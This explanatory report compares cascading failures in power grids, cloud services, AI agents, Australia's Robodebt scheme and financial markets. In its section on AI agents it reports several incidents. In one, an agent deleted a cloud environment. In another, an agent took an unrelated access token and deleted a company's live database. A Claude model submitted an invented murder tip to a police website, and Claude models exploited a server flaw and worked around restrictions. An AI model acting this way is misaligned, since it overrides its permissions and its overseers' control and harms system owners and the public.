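| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
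| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The plants connected through the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. When they tripped, they instantly removed more absorption than the earlier 500 MW reduction had removed in 48 seconds.

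According to Alalem Albustami and Taha, the voltage on the 400 kV side of that transformer was 417.9 kV just before the trip, still within the normal European range. An overvoltage trip is possible at that voltage because relays often measure the voltage on the plant side of the transformer. A transformer converts voltage by a set ratio, which usually takes at least 30 seconds to change. If the ratio had been chosen to give 220 kV when the grid was at 390 kV, a grid voltage of 417.9 kV would put the plant side at about 236 kV. That is 7% above 220 kV, although the grid was only 4.5% above its nominal 400 kV. Control rooms monitor the grid side and often have no measurement from the plant side.

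Spain's rules allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the highest permitted voltage was at most 5 kV below the level at which plants could disconnect.

As the frequency fell, automatic load shedding disconnected groups of customers to bring demand back into line with generation. Its designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, and in this case it could not stop the collapse. Load shedding can raise a voltage that is already too high, because with fewer customers the lines carry less current and absorb less reactive power, and the grid loses any reactive power the customers' equipment was absorbing. Such schemes also often disconnect small solar installations along with the customers around them.

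The panel used simulations to test what might have prevented the grid failure. Larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow in the last 38 seconds, so these reserves would have had to act automatically. More *inertia*, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

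How quickly controls must act to keep a plant connected depends on how long its relay waits before tripping. Alalem Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026), in *The Race between Protection and Control*, simulated four grids in which many plants were already close to their voltage limits. They found 549 combinations of a plant and a disturbance in which the plant's relay would detect an overvoltage. If the relays waited one second before tripping, 255 of these combinations needed no intervention, because the voltage dropped back by itself. If the relays waited 0.16 seconds, fast automatic controls could prevent the trip in every remaining case. If they waited 0.02 seconds or less, the time the fastest control took to respond, some trips were unavoidable however much reactive power was in reserve.

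In one simulated case, a plant tripped after a customer disconnected, and nine more plants then tripped. Absorbing an extra 48 Mvar of reactive power within about a tenth of a second prevented all ten trips. These results apply to relays that reset as soon as the voltage falls back below the trip level. Many real relays reset only at a lower voltage, and Alalem Albustami and colleagues found that a 2% gap between the two levels can change the required reserve as much as the relay's delay does.

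### Did every device act correctly?

The blackout can be described as a grid failure in which every device did what it should. Load shedding met the requirements, and the renewable plants kept to a fixed ratio because Spanish rules required it.

T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that at least 10 of the disconnections did not meet requirements. Some plants were set to disconnect at voltages they were supposed to withstand. Some also disconnected instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. A relay with such a setting still works as configured, so the fault lies with whoever chose or approved the setting.

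The panel could not establish the cause of most of the trips. The reasons for the two trips near Badajoz were still unknown when it published its factual report in October 2025. Modern Power Systems gives the grid voltage at the first of these two trips as 435.4 kV, just above the level that some plants had to withstand. However, this figure may already include the effect of the trip itself because of how the instruments calculate and time-stamp their readings. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, said some owners had answered the panel's requests by saying they do not record such events.

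Conventional power stations are harder to judge. A Spanish rule from 2000, Operational Procedure 7.4, required larger ones to absorb or supply reactive power according to a formula based on the local voltage. A station passed if at least 9 of 12 samples in an hour, or 75%, met the target. On the morning of the blackout, several stations fell short of 75%, but the panel did not declare them in breach because some may have had exemptions. There was no financial penalty for missing the target, and the rule did not specify how quickly a station had to respond, so a station could pass while responding too slowly to stop a voltage rise that lasted seconds.

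The claim is therefore false for at least ten disconnections, and for most of the others nobody can tell whether it is true. It is also unknown whether the grid would have survived if the rules had been followed in those ten cases.

### Who blames whom

Red Eléctrica blames the power plants for the blackout. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), the company said that the first plants to disconnect had done so incorrectly, because the grid voltage was still within the range they had to withstand. It also said that conventional power stations had not absorbed the required reactive power. It said its own reactors had worked, but could not replace the automatic control that those stations were required to provide. A year after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2026) denied that it had failed.

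The panel's findings support part of this, since some plants disconnected too early and some stations missed their targets. But a normal voltage on the grid does not prove that a relay on the far side of a transformer measured a normal voltage. Red Eléctrica also said that it had planned that day, like any other, "always assuming" that all plants complied with the rules. The company had some means of checking that assumption, since it later calculated how well each station had met its target.

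The generating companies point to the role of the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. According to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, a speaker at the Spanish parliament's inquiry said that companies including Iberdrola had warned Red Eléctrica about oscillations and abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and on the morning it happened. If so, the operator had reason to doubt that the grid was operating normally. Foro Nuclear, which represents the nuclear industry, denies that the regulator's cases against nuclear owners are related to the blackout, according to Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations*.

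The government sides mainly with the operator. Joan Groizard, the state secretary for energy, told the inquiry that the rules were clear but that companies had to obey them. According to Diario Córdoba's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026), he said the regulator took almost five years to approve a new version of Procedure 7.4, which lets renewable plants control voltage, because companies with an economic interest in the old rule opposed the change. But he conceded that nobody had treated it as urgent, because nobody imagined that poor voltage control could black out the whole country. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that the new procedure took full effect in March 2026, eleven months after the blackout.

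In April 2026 the regulator, CNMC, opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and against plants belonging to several companies, including Endesa, Iberdrola and Naturgy. Some of the suspected breaches had lasted for long periods, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). A breach lasting months might have weakened the grid on 28 April, but it cannot by itself explain why the grid collapsed that day. By early December CNMC had calculated its first fines, for minor infringements, and was preparing to send them to the companies, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

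### Northern Virginia, 10 July 2024

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centres. On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of their demand left the grid after a fault on a single 230 kV line. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reported these details in its *Incident Review*.

A device that protects the line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic protection disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds, then tried three times to reconnect it. Such equipment usually does this because many short circuits disappear as soon as the current stops. This one was permanent, so every reconnection caused another short circuit. The first attempt reconnected both ends of the line at once, causing one short circuit. The second and third reconnected one end and then the other, causing two each. Including the original,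 there were six short circuits in 82 seconds.

During each short circuit, the voltage in the area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds. Data centres have *uninterruptible power supplies* for such moments, usually batteries that take over instantly. Many switch the building back to the grid as soon as the grid's voltage recovers. Another type uses a heavy flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch the building back by hand.

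Some data centres also had a counter for voltage dips. If it registered a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, it switched the building to backup power until someone manually switched it back. The third dip came just under 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

For one building, the counter is a sensible precaution. Batteries last only a short time, and repeated dips may mean the supply is about to fail completely. Starting the diesel generators early uses some fuel, but an interruption to the computers or their cooling could cost far more. Losing one building's demand also has little effect on the grid.

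Dozens of buildings can share the same supply area and similar settings. The voltage dips therefore affected many buildings at once, and a single broken line removed as much demand as a large power station supplies. The counters could not distinguish six separate problems from one line that kept reconnecting to the same short circuit. If the third dip had come more than a minute after the first, a counter set to act after three dips in a minute would not yet have acted.

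The loss of demand left the grid with too much generation. The frequency rose from the American standard of 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting *capacitor banks*, equipment that supplies reactive power. Neither value was dangerous, but NERC was concerned that nobody had anticipated the loss. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for customers disconnecting on that scale.

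### Northern Virginia, 22 July 2026

Two years later a similar fault removed about two and a half times as much demand. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented the timeline for PJM, the regional grid operator, and preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion. At 7:56 a.m. a wire on a 230 kV line pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. The short circuit was again permanent, and there were again several automatic attempts to reconnect the line.

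By 7:56:30 the line had short-circuited four times. Three seconds later, Dominion recorded the loss of 2,970 MW of demand. This pattern would have triggered a three-dip counter, but the findings do not show how much of the demand depended on such a counter.

A second group of data centres, with a demand of 1,099 MW, switched to its own generators at 7:57:40. PJM attributes this to the high voltage that followed the loss of the first group. The lines were carrying much less current, so they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose.

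This explanation is plausible, but the timeline does not confirm it. Two more attempts to reconnect the line, one from each end, had failed 15 and 10 seconds before the second loss. These would have caused further voltage dips, and Dominion says only that the data centres disconnected during the reconnection attempts. Some of the 1,099 MW may therefore have disconnected because of low voltage rather than high.

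The two losses total 4,069 MW, somewhat more than the 3,869 MW drop in Dominion's total demand within the minute. PJM gives a rounded figure of 3,800 MW. By any of these figures, it was the largest such loss PJM had experienced and more than a fifth of all demand in Dominion's area.

The utility's protection worked as designed. Its purpose is to isolate a short circuit before it can damage equipment or spread, and it isolated each one within two or three cycles of the alternating current, or at most 50 milliseconds. PJM found no relays that had acted wrongly and no stuck circuit breakers. But a short circuit causes a brief voltage dip even when it is disconnected correctly, and an automatic attempt to reconnect can cause another. The data centres' own equipment reacted to those dips, and the utility did not control that equipment's settings.

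### Why Virginia did not black out

The cascade in Virginia began with a loss of 2,970 MW, followed by a second of 1,099 MW, about 37% as large, and then died out with no large third loss. In Spain, the trips near Badajoz were twice as large as the one near Granada, and those that followed a second later were larger still.

One reason is that the power stations near the data centres in Virginia stayed connected and controlled the voltage automatically. One nearby station absorbed 266 Mvar of reactive power, which is more than Spanish fixed-ratio plants totalling 1,000 MW would have absorbed, and another farther away absorbed 150 Mvar. In Virginia customers disconnected from the grid, whereas in Spain the equipment that disconnected had been holding the voltage down.

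Operators in Virginia also had more time to respond than those in Spain. Some capacitor banks disconnected automatically on high voltage, and operators took further action. Two shunt reactors were connected about two and a half and three and a half minutes after the first loss, which was soon enough to help. The same delay in Spain would have meant connecting them minutes after the collapse.

PJM's size helped limit the rise in frequency. It was serving about 100,000 MW of demand that morning, so the loss was less than 4%, and the frequency rose only to 60.092 Hz. PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. Customers returned to the grid within half an hour. A disorderly return could have caused more trouble, because regaining thousands of megawatts of demand at once can strain a grid just as losing them does.

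The two events show that the loss can grow quickly, but none of this evidence shows how much larger a loss the region could withstand. NERC is now drafting the first reliability standards for large data centres.

### What each side took for granted

In both places, people relied on equipment they did not control. Red Eléctrica assumed that power stations would absorb reactive power as the rules required and that plants would stay connected up to the required voltage. The fixed-ratio plants could operate without responding to voltage only as long as other equipment controlled it. In Virginia, planners assumed that customers would still be drawing power from the grid after the protection had cleared a fault. Each data centre's operator could treat its own disconnection as harmless as long as neighbouring data centres did not disconnect at the same moment.

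The main difference is that Spain had rules about most of this, while Virginia had no comparable rule for data centres. Spanish plants had to withstand voltages within set limits, and conventional stations had reactive power targets, but nobody made sure that settings and actual performance matched these requirements. Better enforcement might therefore have helped in Spain. Rules do not guarantee safe settings, however. Germany once had to change the settings of a large number of solar installations that would all have disconnected at 50.2 Hz.

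The operators also lacked the information to see the danger. They could not tell that a plant had a faulty overvoltage setting until the voltage rose, or that a data centre had a dip counter until the third dip. In Spain, grid operators could neither monitor nor control most solar installations below 1 MW, and often had no measurement of the voltage that a plant's relay was acting on.

Spain had no official voltage violation before the grid went down, because the European scale for classifying incidents counts high voltage as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. The voltage exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's report in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

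More information would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. In January 2025, NERC advised utilities to consider the possible loss of data centres when they set up automatic reconnection. Eighteen months later, a line in Virginia still reconnected to the same short circuit three times in about 20 seconds, and 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid.

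## Case reports from cloud services, AI agents and public agencies

The software that manages a data centre can stop it from serving customers even when the power stays on. Many websites and apps run on computers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. In October 2025, a fault in one of AWS's automatic systems disabled services well outside the company.

### Two copies of one program

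The fault began at 2:48 a.m. on 20 October in northern Virginia, where the computers are (11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October). It affected DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of computers. A service of this size has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which must change whenever AWS adds machines or a machine fails, so software updates them.

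AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the updating works. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines each name should lead to, and another program, the Enactor, applies it. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate locations, so that updates continue if one copy fails. Before a copy starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes any plans much older than the one it just applied.

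That night one copy was unusually slow, and AWS does not say why. The plan numbers in this table are invented, but the steps are the ones AWS describes.

| Step | Slow copy | Fast copy | Plan behind DynamoDB's main address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9, and starts work | | 9 |
| 2 | Waits and retries | Applies plan 30 everywhere | 30 |
| 3 | Reaches the main address and applies plan 10 | Starts deleting old plans | 10 |
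| 4 | | Deletes plan 10 | None |

Both copies followed their rules. The slow copy had checked its plan, but that check was out of date by the time it changed the main address. The fast copy deleted plan 10 because it was old, although it was now in use. Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when two processes happen to finish in an unlucky order. The deletion left DynamoDB's name pointing to no machine. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any copy from applying a newer plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

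AWS ran extra copies so that updates would continue if one failed, but it had not protected against a copy running very late. The extra copies made the collision possible, which fits Perrow's argument that safety devices add new interactions.

### Recovery steps that prolonged the outage

Engineers identified the source within 50 minutes and restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but the outage lasted until 2:20 p.m. Nearly 12 of its 14.5 hours came after the repair.

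Much of the delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management software holds a *lease* on each physical server and renews it with a check every few minutes. The software will not place a new virtual server on a machine without a lease. The checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, but customers could not start new ones.

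When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew the leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and it then queued new ones. Suppose the software can handle 100 servers a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. A queue of 400 clears in four minutes. In a queue of 5,000, the first 500 attempts succeed and the other 4,500 expire. If the software adds 4,500 new attempts behind the expired ones, the new ones also expire during the 45 minutes it takes to work through the old ones.

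AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the management software, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

Customers could now start new virtual servers, but a backlog in another system delayed the servers' network settings. *Load balancers* spread traffic over many servers and remove any that fail a health check. Because the settings were late, healthy servers alternately failed and passed this check, and the load balancers kept removing them and putting them back. This overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered another safeguard, which moved traffic out of entire zones and so took working servers out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned this safeguard off, and the healthy servers returned to service.

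The health checks treated any server that failed to answer as broken. Redshift, a data analysis service, had a similar problem. Its software replaces a computer when the computer's credentials expire, but it could not obtain replacements while EC2 was failing. Some Redshift customers had no access to their data until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 14 hours after the main outage ended.

The website for reporting problems also failed. It had switched to another region as designed, and it could bypass the system that supplies customers' account details if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, so the website blocked legitimate customers.

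Outside Amazon, the messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. AWS's account of the mechanism is credible because it is detailed and mostly describes the company's own mistakes. But it is not an outside investigation like the SEC's into Knight Capital, and it does not estimate customers' losses.

### Agents with valid permissions

Unlike the Enactor, which could carry out only the steps engineers had written for it, a language-model agent chooses its own steps, so the people who give it access may not know how it will use that access.

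In mid-December 2025, customers in one AWS region in mainland China could not use Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking their spending. A *Financial Times* report, summarised by GeekWire, cited four people familiar with the matter, who said the 13-hour interruption began after engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes. Kiro had determined that the best option was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable".

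Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. According to a company statement in The Stack, an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected". Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The newspaper had also reported a second disruption involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this one had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

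Both explanations of the December outage can be true. The excessive permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why anyone or anything chose it. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but would probably have tried something less drastic first if asked to fix a problem in a working service. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which makes sense under either explanation.

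Responsibility is harder to divide in a case from April 2026, when an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company. By the founder's account, the agent ran into a mismatch while working on a task and searched the company's files for credentials. It found an *access token* (a string of characters that works like a password for programs) in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token permitted any operation. The agent used it to delete a storage volume with a single command, and the whole sequence took about nine seconds.

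Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the cloud provider that stored the data, explained that the request was authenticated, so Railway's system carried it out like any other. A report in the AI Incident Database put more of the blame on Railway because its tokens gave almost unlimited access, it asked for no confirmation before a destructive action, and it kept the backups where the same deletion could destroy them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware, and extended a policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

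This case borders on intrusion. The agent was working for PocketOS and used a valid PocketOS token, but nobody had given it that token for that task. A person who used a colleague's password in the same way would probably be accused of unauthorised access.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

An AI agent does not intrude on a system when it fills in a form that is open to everyone. In July 2026 Anthropic was using its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. On the night of 18 July the model submitted a tip about one of the killings. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street taken from the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's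 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police found no sign of unauthorised access. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change its view. The form could not mark the text as an example, so the police website received an invented memory presented as a witness's own.

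The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records. Officials did not explain why it had gone to spam, so outsiders cannot judge whether the filter would catch a more convincing tip, such as one with a name and telephone number.

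Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip as one of several incidents and described their real-world impact as "minimal". A White House statement, quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, called the incidents "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

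The incidents differ in kind. In one, a Claude model found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there, which is an intrusion. In another, a model obtained a token that a state agency's website gives to every visitor, and used it to query data for which the agency charges a fee. Two others were mistakes with forms. A model meant to practise on a copy of a government form submitted the real one after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of some forms, but submitted them because it expected one more confirmation page.

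Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it should stop. That does not explain the tip, since no restriction blocked the model. The instructions had a gap, but a person given them would hardly have thought they allowed inventing evidence in a murder case. Anthropic has said it is changing how it trains its models, and it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

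A single false tip takes the police little effort to handle, but a tip line can work only because few people bother to make up tips. An AI agent could overwhelm one by submitting false tips all day.

### Robodebt

Australia's government caused serious harm by applying a faulty calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. Its scheme, widely known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and sought to recover welfare overpayments dating back as far as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on *income averaging*, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA. The government spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, compared this average with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits, and treated the difference as undeclared earnings.

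Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 26 weeks of the year, or $26,000 in total. She then loses her job and receives benefits for the remaining 26 weeks, truthfully reporting each fortnight that she has earned nothing. Suppose the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. (These figures are simplified and are not the actual Australian rates.) Because she has no earnings, she correctly receives the full $600.

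Averaging spreads her $26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 each. Someone who really earned $1,000 a fortnight would lose half of the $850 above the threshold, or $425, and receive $175. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of $425 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, for a total debt of $5,525, although she owes nothing.

The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who wrote a report for the later official inquiry, explained in an Austaxpolicy article why the assumption of steady earnings often fails. Many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours, and students' work follows the academic year, which does not match the tax year. The errors did not cancel out, because the scheme found no debt when averaging made someone's income while on benefits look lower than it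 was.

Before that inquiry began, the report *Accountability and justice* estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion of illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Some people could not answer the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Disproving a debt from 2010–11 could require payslips at least four years old.

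The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprinted. The commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", according to Mortgage Business.

The total of false debts under Robodebt grew only because the government kept repeating the calculation. It was not a cascade, because one person's false debt did not cause the next person's. A circuit breaker triggered by sudden changes would not have tripped.

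### Speed, reversal and who could have noticed

| Case | How quickly the harm occurred | How it ended | Who could have noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS outage | At once, when the address disappeared | Engineers restored most services in 14.5 hours | AWS and its customers |
| PocketOS | About nine seconds | Railway recovered the data after more than 30 hours | PocketOS |
| Philadelphia tip | One form submission | A spam filter stopped it | Anthropic, which had the transcript |
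| Robodebt | Over more than four years | The government cut the averaged debts to zero in 2020 | Recipients, and the agency that held their reports |

People notice quickly when a service stops working. AWS's engineers started work immediately, but the automatic systems kept creating new problems. The Philadelphia tip, by contrast, looked like any other anonymous message. Only Anthropic could tell where it came from, and the company took 72 days to find it and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

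Slow harm can be as hard to stop as fast harm. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to understand what their servers were doing, while the Australian government had more than four years and far more warning. Any recipient who had kept payslips could see that the sum was wrong. The agency could have seen it too, because the calculation used the fortnightly incomes recipients had reported.

How much of the harm can be undone depends on what was lost. AWS could rebuild its address records, and PocketOS got its data back because Railway recovered a volume that the company had thought was gone. The Australian government cancelled the averaged debts and settled a class action in 2020, but it could not give people back the years they had spent being pursued. *Accountability and justice* describes the emotional and psychological harm to many of them as "devastating". If detectives had received the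 false tip and acted on it, they could not have recovered the time they spent on it either.

Noticing a problem also does little good if the people who notice it can't stop it. According to Community Legal Centres Australia, many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running, but the government kept using it. Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, and he told ANU Reporter that at the time he could hardly believe the government had done it.

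## Measurements of systems in use

Researchers find out how often failures happen and how large they usually are by searching months or years of ordinary records for every event of a certain kind, including those that nobody investigated. They can also measure how alike systems are, because similar systems are more likely to fail together.

### Price jumps faster than human reactions

Share prices sometimes jump too quickly for anyone to notice and respond. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) counted such jumps on several exchanges between 2006 and 2011. To qualify, a price had to move in the same direction at least ten times in a row and change by more than 0.8% in total, all within 1.5 seconds. The paper found 18,520 jumps, or about 12 per trading day, with rises about as common as falls.

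A person needs about a second to notice a danger and react. Price jumps lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were roughly ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000, and the sizes of the shortest jumps followed a different statistical pattern from the sizes of jumps lasting over a second. Johnson and colleagues concluded that machines alone set prices at these speeds. They suggested that very fast programs have to be simple, so there are few strategies to choose from and many programs accidentally make the same trade at once. They had only price data, and acknowledged that testing rival explanations might require data on who made each trade.

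In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) offered a rival explanation, blaming an order type called an *intermarket sweep order*. American rules generally stop an exchange from executing an order at a worse price than the best one available on another exchange. A trader who uses a sweep order takes over that duty by simultaneously sending matching orders to the other exchanges. But the rules protect only the best price on each exchange, not the offers behind it.

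Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,500 shares quickly, and these buyers are waiting on two exchanges:

| | Exchange A | Exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| Best price | 500 shares at $10.00 | 500 shares at $10.00 |
| Next price | 500 shares at $9.80 | 5,000 shares at $9.99 |

The trader sells 500 shares at $10.00 on each exchange, which satisfies the rule, then sweeps the last 500 into exchange A. The price there drops 2%, although buyers on exchange B would have paid $9.99.

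Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 price jumps from the four most volatile months of the six-year period, more than a quarter of the total. Sweep orders started 68% of them, automatic routing between exchanges started 5%, and the rest fit neither pattern. The average jump was 2.45% and took 0.41 seconds. In one, Goldman Sachs shares fell by 1.6% over 58 trades, 57 of them marked as sweeps, and immediately recovered.

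If one trader's sweep order can cause a price jump, the jump does not require trading programs to react to each other. Johnson and colleagues doubted that regulation was responsible, because rises and falls were equally common. That argument excludes only rules that apply to falling prices, and sweep orders can push prices up or down.

The sweep-order explanation lacks a comparison with ordinary trading. Sweeps made up 87% of the trades in the jumps, compared with 32% of all volume on the day of the 2010 Flash Crash, according to a study that Golub and colleagues cite. The difference suggests a real connection, but they did not count how many sweep orders caused no jump.

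More recent data point to a shortage of waiting orders. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded American stocks in each of two years. They found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, or about five and 15 per stock. Of the 2021 jumps, 492 occurred on 28 January, including 444 in American Airlines during a *short squeeze*, when traders who have bet on a lower price rush to buy the shares back. Without that day, the 2021 count would be 969, still 84% higher than in 2014. The two years' samples had 81 stocks in common.

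In both years the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before a jump began, and the largest price changes came with small trading volumes. Most jumps happened just after the market opened or closed, when few orders are waiting. Henrichs and colleagues concluded that brief shortages of liquidity were the main mechanism, and that an order from a person or a program could set off a jump. They could not see the full list of waiting orders, so they had to infer that cancelled orders had caused the shortages. On this evidence, most of the 18,520 jumps were probably caused by single orders placed when few others were waiting, rather than by cascades.

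### Whether fast traders calm or worsen extreme moves

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that when prices moved sharply, high-frequency traders on average traded against the movement and absorbed the imbalance left by other traders, rather than withdrawing, which could have made the market thin. It found little evidence that they caused extreme movements. An earlier version of the study used Nasdaq trading from 2008 and 2009, according to FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*.

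This calming effect was limited to movements in single stocks. When several stocks moved sharply at once, fast traders took more liquidity from the market than they supplied. An average over all extreme movements hides these occasions, which matter most for a market-wide crash.

Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019), in *HFTs and Flash Events*, reached a different conclusion even for short price movements. They studied 74 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010 and found that fast traders significantly worsened extreme movements lasting 1.5 seconds, while slower traders helped prices recover. Their results were ambiguous for crashes that met Johnson and colleagues' definition.

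The studies may disagree partly because they define "extreme" differently. Henrichs and colleagues say a common definition is the largest 0.1% of ten-second price changes. A trading day has 2,340 ten-second periods, so an average stock would have about two such movements a day. By contrast, Henrichs and colleagues counted only about five jumps per stock in all of 2014. Fast traders could plausibly cushion the milder movements and worsen the sharpest ones. Both datasets are also more than 15 years old, so neither can show how today's trading programs behave.

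### How blackouts and outages spread

Large blackouts are much more common than a bell curve would predict, a pattern statisticians call a *heavy tail*. Carreras, Newman and colleagues reported this pattern in 2004, in 15 years of North American blackout records. If the number of blackouts above a given size halves each time that size doubles, the rare large ones do as much total damage as the frequent small ones. A few quiet years therefore give a poor estimate of the average loss, because most of the damage may come from an event that has not happened yet.

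The largest blackouts are too rare to show how a cascade usually grows, so Ian Dobson, an electrical engineer at Iowa State University, used the routine records that utilities keep of every line outage. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) followed outages across the network using records that included those of the Bonneville Power Administration in the north-western United States.

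Dobson's method groups outages by time. An outage more than an hour after the previous one starts a new cascade. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation, which the method treats as caused by the previous one. From these generations, the method estimates the *branching ratio*, the average number of failures that each failure directly triggers.

| Generation | Outages (invented numbers) | Ratio to the previous generation |
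|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | |
| Second | 20 | 0.2 |
| Third | 8 | 0.4 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0.5 |
| Fifth | 0 | 0 |

Here 132 outages led to 32 more, an overall branching ratio of 0.24. A cascade can grow without a natural limit when the ratio reaches one. The overall ratio is well below that level, but most of the outages belong to cascades that stopped at once, and the ratio more than doubled in those that continued. Dobson found a similar rise after the first generation in real records.

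The main objection is that timing does not prove cause. If a storm brings down ten lines over half an hour, the method counts the outages as a cascade, even though the storm caused each one directly. The estimates therefore describe how outages cluster better than they predict what would happen if a utility prevented the first one.

### Counting data-centre losses

Records of sudden losses of data-centre demand, such as those in northern Virginia, cover a much shorter period. NERC counted two losses above 1,000 MW in 2025, and many more above 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association. Utility Dive reports a loss of 1,800 MW in February 2025, after a transmission fault in the eastern grid, and another of 428 MW the same month.

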